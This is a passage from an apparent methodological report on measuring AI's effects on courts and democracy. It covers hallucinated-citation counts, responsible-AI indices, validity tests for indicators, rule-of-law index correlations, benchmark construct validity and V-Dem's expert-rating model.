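Suppose that lawyers and litigants in some country file 1,000 documents with invented citations in a year, and that judges notice and write about 10 percent of them. A researcher who finds every such judgment will record 100 cases. The next year judges have heard about the problem, opposing lawyers run each citation through a checker, and the detection rate rises to 30 percent. The researcher now records 300 cases:

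year 1: 1,000 × 0.10 = 100

year 2: 1,000 × 0.30 = 300

Reports have tripled while the true number of bad filings has stayed at 1,000. The courts may even be better off, because they now catch 300 of them instead of 100.

Charlotin acknowledges these limits. The legal data company Vaquill quotes the database's inclusion rule, which covers documents in which a court addresses the use of AI, "whether established or merely alleged", in more than a passing reference. The rule excludes the wider set of fake citations that no court discussed. An entry therefore requires two events at different stages of the path. Somebody relied on a chatbot without checking, which is a response, and a judge noticed and wrote about it, which is an institutional action. The count rises if more people fail to check or if judges notice more of the cases.

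The database is also a poor guide to which countries have the problem. Vaquill found that 68 percent of the 2,184 entries in October 2026 came from the United States. Charlotin told Robert that coverage of the United States is particularly strong because court information there is more accessible. A ranking of countries by number of entries would partly reflect how easily outsiders can read their judgments, and a government could improve its position by publishing fewer judgments.

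Falling counts need to be interpreted with the same care. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. That is plausible, especially as more lawyers are using AI, but judges may also have stopped remarking on something that no longer surprises them. If the detection rate had fallen from 30 percent in the first quarter to 24 percent in the third, that would explain the whole decline between those quarters.

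Late entries could also account for some of it. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390. If they cover the whole database, the other 944 decisions date from before 2026. The database held only about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, so the count for those earlier years would have grown by about a third after they ended. If the count for the third quarter of 2026 also grew by a third, it would reach about 500 and pass the first quarter's current 462, although the first quarter's count may still rise too.

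Two British counts show how much a total depends on the rule for inclusion. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 court cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) has 100 entries. It covers the whole United Kingdom, including tribunals, goes back to early 2025, and includes suspected and disputed cases. Some judgments may account for more than one entry. Neither total is wrong, and the fourfold difference between them comes mostly from what each one counts rather than from AI.

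In another of the Bureau's cases, a police officer used Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's personal statement, and asked it for a text that would obtain the highest sentence and make a judge weep. A list of fake citations would probably omit this case, though it is arguably a more serious threat to a fair trial than an invented precedent, which the other side can look up.

A better method is to draw a sample and check everything in it. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations in 2025 alone were invented. Journals and preprint servers had caught only a fraction of these errors. Because the audit did not rely on editors noticing them, changes in editors' vigilance could not distort the trend.

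Courts could do the same on a small scale. If an evaluator drew 2,000 filings at random each year, looked up every citation and found invented citations in 20 filings, the estimated rate would be 1 percent, with a margin of error from roughly 0.6 to 1.5 percent. Repeating the procedure each year would show whether the rate had changed, but it would cover only mistakes that are easy to verify. As Hicks points out, AI's legal mistakes range from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client, and a database lookup won't find such arguments.

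### Rules about AI are not effects of AI

Governments' rules on AI are even easier to count than incidents because governments publish them. The most detailed count is the Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers 135 countries and jurisdictions. From November 2023 to September 2025, a network of more than 160 researchers, reviewers and coordinators collected evidence on 376 policy frameworks, 828 government initiatives and 615 initiatives by civil society organisations (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026, *Global Index on Responsible AI*).

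Seventeen of the index's 38 indicators concern government policy on subjects such as human oversight, redress and public procurement. Together they supply 60 percent of a country's score before any penalty. A country can earn up to 22 points on each, with up to 16 for laws, strategies and other frameworks and up to six for programmes or institutions the government has set up. Of the 16, up to 12 depend on the type of document and whether it is binding. Provisions for carrying it out, such as a responsible body, a plan, a budget and monitoring, are worth one point altogether.

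Adeleke and colleagues state that the index covers the existence and characteristics of governance measures. It does not directly assess whether those measures are effective, or measure the real-world impact of AI systems on human rights, democratic governance or social outcomes. If the invented country passed a binding law requiring judges to review every machine draft, its score for human oversight could rise in the next edition even if each judge still signed 40 drafts a day without reading them.

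An evaluator who compares countries' scores with the quality of their courts to see whether such laws work would need to use the policy scores alone. Another 30 percent of the overall score comes from "enabling conditions", which include the World Bank's Rule of Law indicator, two V-Dem indices and data from the World Justice Project. Using the overall score would make the comparison partly circular, because countries with good courts score higher on responsible AI simply from how the score is built.

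One part of the index does cover how governments use AI. A country loses 4 percent of its score for one documented use of a system that poses an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, and up to 10 percent for four or more. This penalty affects 35 countries. Like other incident counts, it relies on public reports, which Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge may be scarce where civil society is weak or information is restricted. A government that jails the journalists who would expose its surveillance system may therefore avoid the penalty.

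The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American research group, publishes the Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values Index. Adeleke and colleagues describe it as examining how far national AI policies and practices align with democratic values and international governance frameworks, although its title suggests a measure of AI's effect on democracy. CAIDP asks a fixed set of questions about each country, including whether it has endorsed the OECD's principles on AI and whether the public can take part in making AI policy. The Global Index covers each document in more detail, while CAIDP gives more attention to international commitments. Both indexes describe safeguards, which may influence every stage of the path but are not a stage themselves.

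### Where to look for candidate indicators

Evaluators choosing indicators for elections can start from a list that the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies, drew up for online platforms and search engines. CERRE's *Systemic Risk in Digital Services* (2024) used focus groups and interviews with 27 people, among them election monitors and regulators, to identify 13 possible negative effects. Seven concern the running of an election, including loss of trust in how officials organise the vote, harassment that drives people off electoral commissions, misdirection about how to register or vote, and widespread refusal to accept the result. The other six concern voters' choices, and include unfair access for candidates and deliberate manipulation.

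CERRE matches these effects to 26 metrics or types of data at different stages of the path from the AI system to the institution. Exposure to disinformation comes early, and turnout over successive elections comes much later. CERRE proposes turnout as evidence of voter suppression, but turnout also varies with how close the race is and how much people dislike the candidates. CERRE also makes a more specific proposal, to track the diversity of candidate lists across elections as evidence of whether online abuse is deterring women and minorities from standing.

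The main obstacle is access to data. CERRE assumes that only the platforms hold the data for 16 of the 26 metrics. Outsiders can get polling results, observers' reports and candidate lists, but these come mostly from the late stages, where the effect of a platform or an AI system is hardest to isolate.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, starts from the severity of a risk. *Bridging Policy and Research under the DSA* (Katzy-Reinshagen, Beyer and colleagues, 2026) divides severity into three dimensions. Scale is the intensity of the impact, regardless of how many people it affects. Scope is how widely the impact spreads across communities, regions, languages or platforms. Remediability is how feasible it is to correct or reverse the damage.

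Katzy-Reinshagen and colleagues use the unequal promotion of political content by recommendation algorithms as their case study. They insist that no single indicator can show whether a risk is systemic. A researcher might assess scale by comparing the reach of rival parties' posts, scope by comparing how long moderators take to act in different languages, and remediability by measuring how often removed material reappears.

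The dimensions are useful, but the tables need editing before anyone applies them. Scale is meant to be independent of the number of people affected, but its metrics include impressions and unique viewers, so an evaluator who used the tables unchanged could measure audience size twice and report one of the results as intensity. The indicator for the growth of political accounts has the same three metrics as the one for boosted posts, and none of them counts followers.

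The Council of Europe's HUDERIA is a method for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council published it in 2024 as voluntary guidance to accompany its AI convention. Unlike CERRE's list of metrics, HUDERIA is a procedure. Assessors analyse the context in which the system will operate, then consult the people it may affect, rate the possible harms and plan how to reduce them. The ratings cover scale, scope, reversibility and probability, so they overlap heavily with ISD's.

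HUDERIA is the best fit for the invented courts because it deals with one system in one setting. The consultation could turn up indicators that no general list contains. For example, a clerk might mention that claims in poor handwriting always end up on the slow track. But a rating of "serious" or "unlikely" is a judgement, and the evaluator needs measurements to support it.

CERRE, ISD and HUDERIA all focus on harm. An evaluator who used only these sources could find that the court system did or did not do damage, but could hardly find that it helped. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (Reber, 2025) partly fills this gap by listing 13 uses of AI and the benefit designers hope for from each. For example, a tool that explains legislation is meant to increase citizens' engagement with the law and their trust in it. Reber also helps direct Democratic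 Commons, a French project that first sets out democratic principles for civic platforms and then derives indicators from them.

Trust is a questionable indicator of benefit, because a fluent but false explanation might also increase it. Improved understanding of the law is closer to the tool's purpose, and researchers can test it.

### Six indicators for the invented courts

The evaluator chooses two indicators for each attribute.

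| Attribute | Indicator | Stage | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to justice | Median time from claim to signed decision, by type of claim | Institutional action | More judges or fewer claims |
| Access to justice | Share of fast-track claims that needed a hearing, in the view of judges who review a random sample | System behaviour | A change in the mix of claims |
| Judicial independence | Share of seriously flawed test drafts that judges correct | Response | Judges recognising the test |
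| Judicial independence | Share of 500 archived benefit claims in which the system's draft favours the government, after each update | System behaviour | A change in benefit law |
| Reasoned and predictable decisions | Share of losing parties who can explain correctly why they lost | Response | More parties getting help from a lawyer |
| Reasoned and predictable decisions | Share of closely matched pairs of claims that judges decide in opposite ways | Institutional action | Differences that the matching missed |

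Time to decision may well improve. If the median for rent disputes falls from 180 days to 60, claimants gain something they value, and the evaluator should report that as prominently as any damage. The share of losing parties who understand their decision could also rise, since the AI system may write more plainly than a tired judge. The evaluator measures both indicators before the courts switch the system on, because nobody can reconstruct afterwards what the parties understood at the time.

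The evaluator tests judges in a training exercise with invented case files, so no real claimant is at risk. Some files include a draft that ignores a decisive piece of evidence. Before the system arrives, clerks write these flawed drafts. Suppose judges correct 70 out of 100 of them, and two years later correct 45 out of 100 comparable drafts from the system. The judges have become less likely to depart from a draft when they should, even if no official has pressured them.

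A simpler choice would have been the share of real drafts that judges reject, which the software logs automatically. But a low share could mean that the drafts are good or that nobody reads them, and a high share could mean that the judges are vigilant or that the product is bad. Planting known errors removes most of that ambiguity, though it takes a day of each judge's time.

The archived benefit claims are used to detect interference through the software. If the drafts favour the government in 275 of the 500 claims before an update and in 315 after it, with no change in the law, the increase needs to be explained. It may come from an innocent bug or from a request by the ministry, which is a party in these cases. A change in who applies for benefits can't be the cause, because both versions are tested on the same 500 claims.

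The evaluator records exposure, the number of claims that the system sorts and drafts, separately from the six indicators and uses it to turn counts into rates. The indicators also don't measure the overall state of the judiciary. National ratings of judicial independence give useful background, but they cover every court in the country and would probably not show a problem confined to benefit claims.

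### Counting what is easy to count

Makers of democracy indices have long argued over whether to rely on checkable facts or expert judgement, partly because the facts can miss how an institution works in practice. Evaluators of AI are repeating the mistake of measuring what is convenient. Katzy-Reinshagen and colleagues observe that the platforms' first risk reports under the Digital Services Act tended to focus on symptoms, such as the prevalence of illegal content, and largely neglected the design of the services. The European Commission's guidelines encourage this to some extent. Four of the 13 items that CERRE finds in them for a platform's post-election review are about response times. One national regulator told CERRE that it could check only whether reports met the requirements, but wanted to know whether the measures had any effect.

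The temptation is stronger with AI than it was with countries. Software can collect and score 150,000 chatbot answers for far less than it costs to follow even a few hundred voters through an election, and a sample that large looks authoritative. Companies also control most of the data on exposure, so independent researchers tend to test the product, which they can access.

Unlike country indices, early measurements of the AI system can rule out a path to harm. If a chatbot never gives a wrong deadline, it can't cause voters to miss an election that way, whatever surveys and expert ratings show. Counting a country's statutes can't rule anything out, since a government can ignore all of them. It therefore makes sense to test the system first and drop the harms it can't cause. Most of the remaining budget should go to measuring how voters, judges and officials respond, because a single unmeasured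 fraction there can change the estimated harm tenfold.

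## Testing whether an indicator measures what it claims

The evaluator of the invented courts now has six indicators, and any of them could measure something other than what the evaluator wants. A manufacturer can check a new thermometer against a trusted one, but nobody has a trusted measure of judicial independence. The evaluator therefore has to collect indirect evidence that an indicator's scores follow the pattern real independence would produce.

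### Seven tests

Wallach and colleagues, who adapted political scientists' four-level framework to generative AI, list seven tests of validity. To see how they work, suppose a researcher surveys people in many countries on how much they trust the courts and uses each country's average answer as an indicator of judicial independence.

The simplest test is face validity, or whether the indicator looks reasonable. If public trust in courts is used to measure judicial independence, a lawyer might immediately object that people who like the president can trust a court that takes orders from the president. Anyone can raise such objections, including the people the measurement will affect, but the test is subjective and needs other evidence alongside it.

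An indicator has content validity if it reflects every important part of the definition and nothing outside it. If independence means freedom from pressure by the government, the parties and anyone else, one question about trust doesn't separate these sources of pressure and may miss all three. Content validity can also fail because of a faulty procedure. For example, a bug in the researcher's code could drop one indicator from a total.

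To test convergent validity, the researcher compares the indicator with validated measures of the same concept. If trust is high in countries where legal experts rate independence as low, at least one of the two measures is wrong.

An indicator has discriminant validity if it isn't too highly correlated with measures of different things. If trust in the courts rises and falls with trust in the police, the army and the post office, the survey question about courts probably measures how people feel about the state in general. Some correlation is normal, and no fixed threshold marks it as too high.

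An indicator has hypothesis validity if its scores confirm something researchers already know about the concept. For example, a constitutional court becomes less independent when the government dismisses its judges and appoints allies, so an indicator of judicial independence fails this test if its scores stay level through such an episode.

To test predictive validity, the researcher checks whether the scores predict events that the indicator doesn't include. For example, governments should lose more cases in countries with independent courts. If a country's trust score doesn't help predict how often its government loses, the score is poor evidence of independence.

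Finally, consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measurement. If a ministry tied judges' pay to public trust, judges would have a reason to avoid correct but unpopular rulings.

A failed test doesn't show whether the definition or the measuring procedure is at fault. Wallach and colleagues suggest repeating the test with a different procedure based on the same definition. If the second procedure passes, the first was probably at fault. They also warn that an indicator that passes in one setting may fail in another, so an evaluator who uses it in a new setting has to test it again. They don't specify how much evidence is enough, only that decisions with higher stakes need more.

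### Four indices with different definitions and similar scores

The published rule of law indices do well on convergent validity, perhaps too well given how differently they define the rule of law. Versteeg and Ginsburg (2017) compared four of them in *Measuring the Rule of Law*. The World Bank's index emphasises the absence of crime and the security of people and property. The Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, emphasises private property and the absence of corruption, while Freedom House concentrates on civil liberties and equality. The World Justice Project's definition is the broadest of the four.

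All four rule-of-law indices correlate highly, although their definitions differ enough that their scores should correlate only weakly. For three of them, every pairwise correlation is above 0.95, where 1 would mean that the scores rise and fall exactly together. All four also correlate with a widely used measure of corruption. Versteeg and Ginsburg suggest that the indices may capture something broader than the rule of law, such as impartial administration. They conclude that the similarity comes from how the publishers measure the concept rather than how they define it. One possible cause is that the publishers rely on the perceptions of experts who have limited information and may fall back on a country's general reputation.

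Of the seven tests, the indices pass the one for convergent validity and fail the one for discriminant validity, though the failure is less complete than it looks. Two of the four definitions include corruption, so those indices should correlate with a corruption measure. The World Bank also uses Freedom House and the World Justice Project as sources, which guarantees some agreement. Finally, crime, corruption and repression may occur together in most countries, in which case accurate indices of each would also correlate.

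Møller and Skaaning (2011), in *On the limited interchangeability of rule of law measures*, found that several widely used indices are based on different attributes, cover different sets of countries and do not correlate highly. The indices also support different explanations of what causes the rule of law. They therefore advise researchers to check each index against their own definition of the rule of law instead of choosing the one with the most convenient coverage.

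The two studies differ on the size of the correlations, which depends on the indices and countries included, but their practical advice is compatible. Even if two indices correlate at 0.95, an evaluator of AI in courts should not use one based largely on measures of property rights and corruption, because the few countries where courts and corruption diverge could be the ones that matter.

### Low correlations between the parts

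Voigt argues that researchers should measure each part of the rule of law separately because the correlations between the parts are low. His measures of judicial independence and judicial accountability correlate at 0.01 across the 38 countries with data on both. Judicial independence and prosecutorial independence, which sound closely related, correlate at 0.32. The highest correlation, 0.83, is between judicial review and constitutional review, but the constitutional review score includes the judicial review score.

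Voigt's results fit Versteeg and Ginsburg's explanation. His measures come from sources as different as constitutions, judges' salaries and surveys of firms, so one expert's general impression of a country can't influence them all. However, poor indicators also produce low correlations. Suppose two parts of the rule of law truly correlate at 0.8, but half the variation in each indicator is random error. The indicators will then correlate at only 0.4, and a researcher could mistake this error for a real difference between the parts.

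Voigt's measure of judicial accountability may not measure what it claims. It comes from asking firms how often others pay bribes for favourable judgments, and a higher score means less bribery. It should therefore correlate positively with Transparency International's corruption index, on which a higher score also means less corruption. Across 53 countries, however, the correlation is −0.23, which is too weak to distinguish from zero, whereas a good measure would give a clearly positive figure. Either the survey question is poor or someone reversed a scale. Voigt's evidence still counts against treating the rule of law as a single quantity, though less strongly than the near-zero correlations suggest.

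Some of the differences are probably real. In *Unpacking the Rule of Law*, Ríos-Figueroa and Staton (2008) reviewed measures of judicial independence and found strong evidence that measures of legal rules and measures of actual practice capture distinct concepts. Several measures of practice had considerable support, and the measures of legal rules had less.

### Agreement on levels and agreement on changes

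Versteeg and Ginsburg's correlations compare countries with one another, but an evaluator of AI needs to know whether an indicator would register a change within one country. Two indicators can be almost perfectly correlated across countries even if they are hardly correlated over time within a single country.

Suppose that each of two indicators equals a country's true level of judicial independence plus an error, and that the errors are independent of the truth and of each other. Variance measures how widely values are spread around their average. Let the true levels have a variance of 1 across countries, and each indicator's errors a variance of 0.05. The indicators have only the true level in common, so

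correlation of levels = 1 / (1 + 0.05) = 0.95

Now take the change from one year to the next. Countries change slowly, so let the true yearly change have a variance of 0.01. If each year brings a fresh error, the measured change contains two of them, this year's and last year's, with a combined variance of 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. Then

correlation of changes = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10) = 0.09

Subtracting last year's score removes the large, lasting differences between countries, which both indicators captured well. It leaves a small true change and twice the error variance of a single year's score. A typical true change is 0.1 (the square root of 0.01), while a typical error in the measured change is about 0.32. If AI altered judicial independence by as much as everything else combined does in an ordinary year, the effect would be about a third the size of that error.

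Averaging over many countries reduces the noise, but not by enough. Suppose AI lowered independence by 0.1 in every country that adopted it. For that effect to be twice its standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty, the evaluator would have to compare about 88 countries that had adopted AI with 88 that had not. The evaluator couldn't find 88 countries for the second group, because hardly any country is without AI.

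Assuming that errors are independent from year to year is pessimistic. An expert who is too generous to a country this year will probably be too generous next year, and subtracting one year's score from the next removes that shared error. If an indicator's errors in successive years correlate at 0.9, the changes correlate at 0.50 instead of 0.09. Measuring change over a longer period also helps, even if the errors are independent. Over ten years of independent yearly changes, the variance of the true change grows to 0.10 and the correlation again reaches 0.50, but by then the courts would have replaced the AI system several times.

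Real indices show the same pattern. Kołczyńska and Bürkner (2021), in *Marketplace of indicators*, compared four rule of law indices in 62 countries over 14 to 21 years. The indices came from V-Dem, the World Bank, the Democracy Barometer and the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA. For each pair of indices, they calculated the correlation between countries' average scores. They also calculated the correlation between the two indices over time within each country, then averaged these correlations across countries.

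| Pair of indices | Between countries | Within countries, over time |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem and International IDEA | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| World Bank and Democracy Barometer | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| V-Dem and World Bank | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| Democracy Barometer and International IDEA | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| V-Dem and Democracy Barometer | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| World Bank and International IDEA | 0.95 | 0.04 |

V-Dem and International IDEA agree most closely over time because IDEA takes most of its data from V-Dem. For every other pair of indices, the correlation over time was significantly negative in 8 to 21 percent of countries. After 2010, for instance, the rule of law in Austria got worse according to the Democracy Barometer but better according to International IDEA.

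A low correlation between the indices can mean that little changed in a country and each index recorded different noise. All four indices show a decline in the rule of law in Poland after 2015, so they can detect a large enough change. An AI system that sorts rent disputes is unlikely to cause a change that large.

The choice of index can also reverse a conclusion about causes. Kołczyńska and Bürkner used four indices to test whether the rule of law affects public support for democracy in Europe. They found that a stronger rule of law reduces support when measured with three of the indices, but increases it when measured with the Democracy Barometer. All four results were statistically significant, so a researcher who used only one index would have had no warning that another could reverse the result. Most researchers use only one index. Of ten recent articles they examined in leading political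 science journals, seven used the World Bank's index, and only one discussed the alternatives.

### Validity in tests of language models

Researchers test language models with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews how well benchmark makers establish construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability or behaviour in question. The reviewers started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model reduced them to 522. Then 29 experts read those articles and kept 445, each of which introduced or substantially changed a benchmark.

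The experts recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the evidence for the authors' conclusions. The main counts were:

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Articles that defined what they measured | 78.2% |
| Definitions that were contested | 47.8% |
| Benchmarks that used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Benchmarks whose tasks came only from readily available datasets | 12.3% |
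| Articles that used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Articles that gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Convenient datasets can distort a result in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so they don't test how a model copes with awkward ones. A developer who tested the invented courts' system only on published judgments would have a similar problem, because courts tend to publish unusual cases and the system would mostly handle routine ones.

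The review covers academic conferences, so it omits many benchmarks that AI companies release themselves. One expert coded most of the articles alone. When two experts coded the same 46 articles, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect, so small differences between the percentages mean little. But coding error couldn't plausibly turn 16 percent into a majority. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in testing language models, rightly points out that many articles lack the analysis to support strong claims, but that the missing statistics don't prove the reported differences between models are noise.

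Evidence on predictive validity is scarcer and more worrying. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites a study by Ahmed Alaa and colleagues, which found that high scores on medical exam questions do not predict how well models perform on real clinical records. A justice ministry would make the same unsupported inference if it bought a drafting system because the system had passed a bar exam.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tests 56 AI benchmarks for convergent and discriminant validity. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues for a stricter approach from psychology, based on a nomological network, which is a theory of how a concept relates to other concepts and to observable things. Benchmark makers who used one would have to state which scores should rise together and which should not, and a wrong prediction would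 count against the benchmark.

### Time to judgment

One of the six indicators for the invented courts is the median time from claim to signed decision, which is a proxy for access to justice. Suppose the median for rent disputes falls from 180 days to 60 after the courts adopt the AI system, and the evaluator runs all seven tests and gets the following invented results.

| Test | What the evaluator checks | Result |
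|---|---|---|
| Face | Whether judges, lawyers and tenants' advisers find the indicator reasonable | Pass. They all regard a long wait as a barrier to justice. |
| Content | Whether it covers the whole definition of access to justice | Fail. It leaves out cost, the chance to be heard, and people who never file a claim. |
| Convergent | Dates in lawyers' own files | Partial pass. Lawyers count 75 days, because the software starts the clock only when a claim is complete. |
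| Discriminant | Whether the median depends on how long judges spend reading each draft | Fail. The fastest courts are the ones where judges read least. |
| Hypothesis | Old records from districts that lost judges | Pass. The median rose each time. |
| Predictive | Whether claimants later abandon fewer claims where the median has fallen | Pass for rent disputes, fail for welfare benefits. |
| Consequential | What the ministry does with the figures | Fail. It publishes a ranking of courts, and judges near the bottom start signing drafts sooner. |

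The median can also fall while many claimants wait longer. If every claim used to take 180 days, and 60 out of 100 now take 60 days on a fast track while the other 40 take 300, the median has fallen to 60 days even though 40 claimants wait four months longer. The evaluator should report the median and how long the slowest tenth of cases take.

The discriminant failure is the most serious, because it means that the indicator can improve while the courts' reasoning gets worse. Suppose that experienced lawyers read 200 decisions from before the system and 200 from after it, without knowing which are which. They find that 85 percent of the earlier decisions answer the losing party's main argument, but only 65 percent of the later ones do. Suppose also that the courts used to decide 1,000 rent disputes a year and now decide 1,500. Then

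before: 1,000 × 0.85 = 850 adequate decisions and 150 inadequate ones

after: 1,500 × 0.65 = 975 adequate decisions and 525 inadequate ones

More people than before get a properly reasoned decision, and they get it sooner. But the number who win or lose without one has more than tripled. Time to judgment shows the improvement but not this increase.

The indicator is still worth keeping because claimants plainly care about delay. After correcting the starting date, the evaluator can use it as evidence of how long people wait for a decision when their claims reach one. It isn't evidence of access to justice as a whole, and a vendor who presents it as evidence of better judging is wrong.

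### Which failures carry over to AI

Agreement between measures is as hard to interpret for AI systems as it is for countries. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 42.6 percent reused data from existing ones, so two benchmarks may give similar results because they share questions, much as International IDEA's index follows V-Dem's. Stronger models also tend to score higher on most tests, like well-governed countries on most indices. A legal reasoning benchmark could therefore rank 50 models in almost the same order as a mathematics benchmark, and still miss that an update had made one model's legal reasoning worse.

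Discriminant failures can also come from the training data. Wallach and colleagues cite research in which models' results on mathematical problems correlated with how often particular numbers appeared in their training data, which should have nothing to do with mathematical reasoning. An AI system that drafts court decisions might do better on common types of claim simply because its training data included more of them, and an average score would hide how it handled the rare ones.

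Random error is easier to reduce when testing software. An evaluator can run the same test on the same version of an AI system 100 times and average the results, but nobody can repeat 2019 in Poland to measure its courts again. In the earlier calculation, averaging 100 runs would cut each indicator's error variance from 0.05 to 0.0005, and the correlation between changes would rise from 0.09 to 0.91. Averaging reduces only errors that vary from run to run. If the test claims are unrepresentative, all 100 runs will be wrong in the same way. Repeating the software test also doesn't reduce the noise in expert ratings of the judiciary.

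Hypothesis validity is also easier to test with software, because an evaluator can deliberately damage a copy of the AI system and check whether the indicator changes. In the invented courts, the system's drafts favour the government in 275 of 500 archived benefit claims. The evaluator could alter a copy so that it switches one in five of the remaining 225 drafts to the government's side. The indicator should then rise to about 320. If it doesn't, it would also miss real interference of that size. The evaluator can't corrupt a country's judges to test an index in the same way, so there will always be stronger evidence that an indicator detects a biased draft than that it detects a judge who has stopped resisting one.

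## Asking experts and checking them for bias

Software tests can't show whether a ministry official has privately tried to influence a judge, or whether judges feel free to reject a draft. People who work in the courts or study them are the most likely to know, so evaluators ask them for ratings. V-Dem publishes its method, code and experts' individual ratings, so outsiders can examine the weaknesses of this approach in detail.

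About 85 percent of V-Dem's experts are academics. For each set of questions, at least three of the five experts should be nationals or permanent residents of the country, and V-Dem excludes people with close ties to a political party or senior officials. It keeps the experts' names secret, partly because some governments might punish them, and each expert works without seeing the others' ratings. Coppedge and colleagues report that the team tested characteristics such as sex, age and education, and that only country of origin consistently predicted how an expert rates a country. Domestic experts gave harsher ratings.

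### How V-Dem turns ratings into scores

Experts who know a country equally well may still use a scale differently. For example, V-Dem asks experts how free a country is from political killings. The answers run from 0, where killings are systematic and top leaders typically approve of them, to 4, where there are none. A country gets a 2 if killings happen occasionally and a 3 if there are a few isolated cases, so two experts who know of the same six deaths could reasonably choose different answers.

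Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, treat each rating as the result of two steps. The expert first forms an impression of the country's true level on a continuous scale, with some error. The expert then reports the category in which that impression falls. The boundaries between categories are the expert's thresholds, and they differ from person to person. So does reliability, which the model represents by σ, the typical size of an expert's errors. The probability that an expert reports a given category is

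F((upper threshold − true level) / σ) − F((lower threshold − true level) / σ)

where F is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

Suppose a court's true level of independence is 0.8, and an expert, Ada, reports a 3 whenever she perceives a level between 0.5 and 1.5. If her typical error is 0.5, the probability that she reports a 3 is 0.64. If her typical error is 1.5, the probability falls to 0.26, and her rating is much weaker evidence about the court.

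V-Dem has only the categories that experts report, so its model estimates the true levels, the thresholds and the errors together from the pattern of agreement and disagreement among the experts. The model gives more weight to experts with smaller errors. V-Dem publishes a central estimate for each country and year, with a range that has a 68 percent probability of containing the true level.

### Correcting for strict and lenient experts

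A second expert, Bruno, is stricter than Ada. Each of his thresholds is 0.6 higher than hers, so he reports a 3 only for levels between 1.1 and 2.1. Ada and Bruno rate the courts in two different countries, both of which have a true level of 0.8. Ada reports a 3 and Bruno reports a 2. A reader who compared the raw ratings would conclude that Ada's country has the more independent courts.

V-Dem has two main ways to discover such differences. In bridge coding, an expert also rates a second country over a long period, so the model can compare that expert with the people who normally rate it. But few experts know two countries well enough. V-Dem therefore also uses anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary cases that anyone can rate without local knowledge. Here are Ada's and Bruno's ratings of four imaginary courts, assuming for simplicity that neither makes random errors:

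| Imaginary court | True level | Ada's rating | Bruno's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | −0.2 | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 0.8 | 3 | 2 |
| Fourth | 1.8 | 4 | 3 |

Bruno's rating is one point lower every time, although both experts read the same descriptions. The model can therefore treat his 2 as roughly equal to her 3 and give the two countries similar scores.

Once the experts' thresholds are known, disagreement can make an estimate more precise. If both experts rated the same court, Ada's 3 would put the court's level between 0.5 and 1.5, and Bruno's 2 would put it between 0.1 and 1.1. Only a level between 0.5 and 1.1 fits both ratings.

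The correction is less complete with real data. Coppedge and colleagues put the number of bridge coders at 600 to 700, out of more than 5,000 experts. Vignettes are optional for most experts, and those who take part usually rate them for about a fifth of their questions. Some vignettes also fail because experts disagree about which imaginary case is worse. V-Dem replaced the worst-performing vignettes, around 20 percent of the total, in its 2018 update.

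Because the overlap between countries is still thin, the model starts from the experts' average rating for each country and moves away from it only where the data justify it. When Pemstein and colleagues instead started every country from the middle of the scale, the Dutch score for freedom from political killings dropped in 2013–14, the one period in which all the raters agreed that there were none. Starting from the average avoids this absurd result, but it leaves strict or lenient ratings largely uncorrected where the model has few comparisons.

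V-Dem's team also avoids counting one judgement many times. The project's online form lets an expert drag a single rating across decades, so if no expert changes a rating for 20 years, the model treats those years as one observation. An evaluator who surveys experts on AI every year should take the same precaution, because an expert who repeats last year's answer may not have looked at the courts again.

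### When all the experts shift together

The model can detect that Bruno is stricter than Ada by comparing their ratings. A change is much harder to detect if both become stricter at the same time.

Suppose Ada and Bruno now rate the same judiciary, at a true level of 0.8. Over the next ten years the judiciary doesn't change, but each expert's thresholds rise by 0.8. Ada's rating falls from 3 to 2 and Bruno's from 2 to 1. They would have given the same ratings if their thresholds had stayed fixed and the judiciary had fallen from 0.8 to 0.0, so we can't tell from that judiciary's ratings alone which of the two happened.

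Coder drift is a change over time in the standard that coders apply. V-Dem's model gives each expert one set of thresholds for all years, so a shift in an expert's standard appears as a change in the country. V-Dem researchers Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues acknowledge in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that if all the experts on a country became stricter at the same time, the model probably could not adjust.

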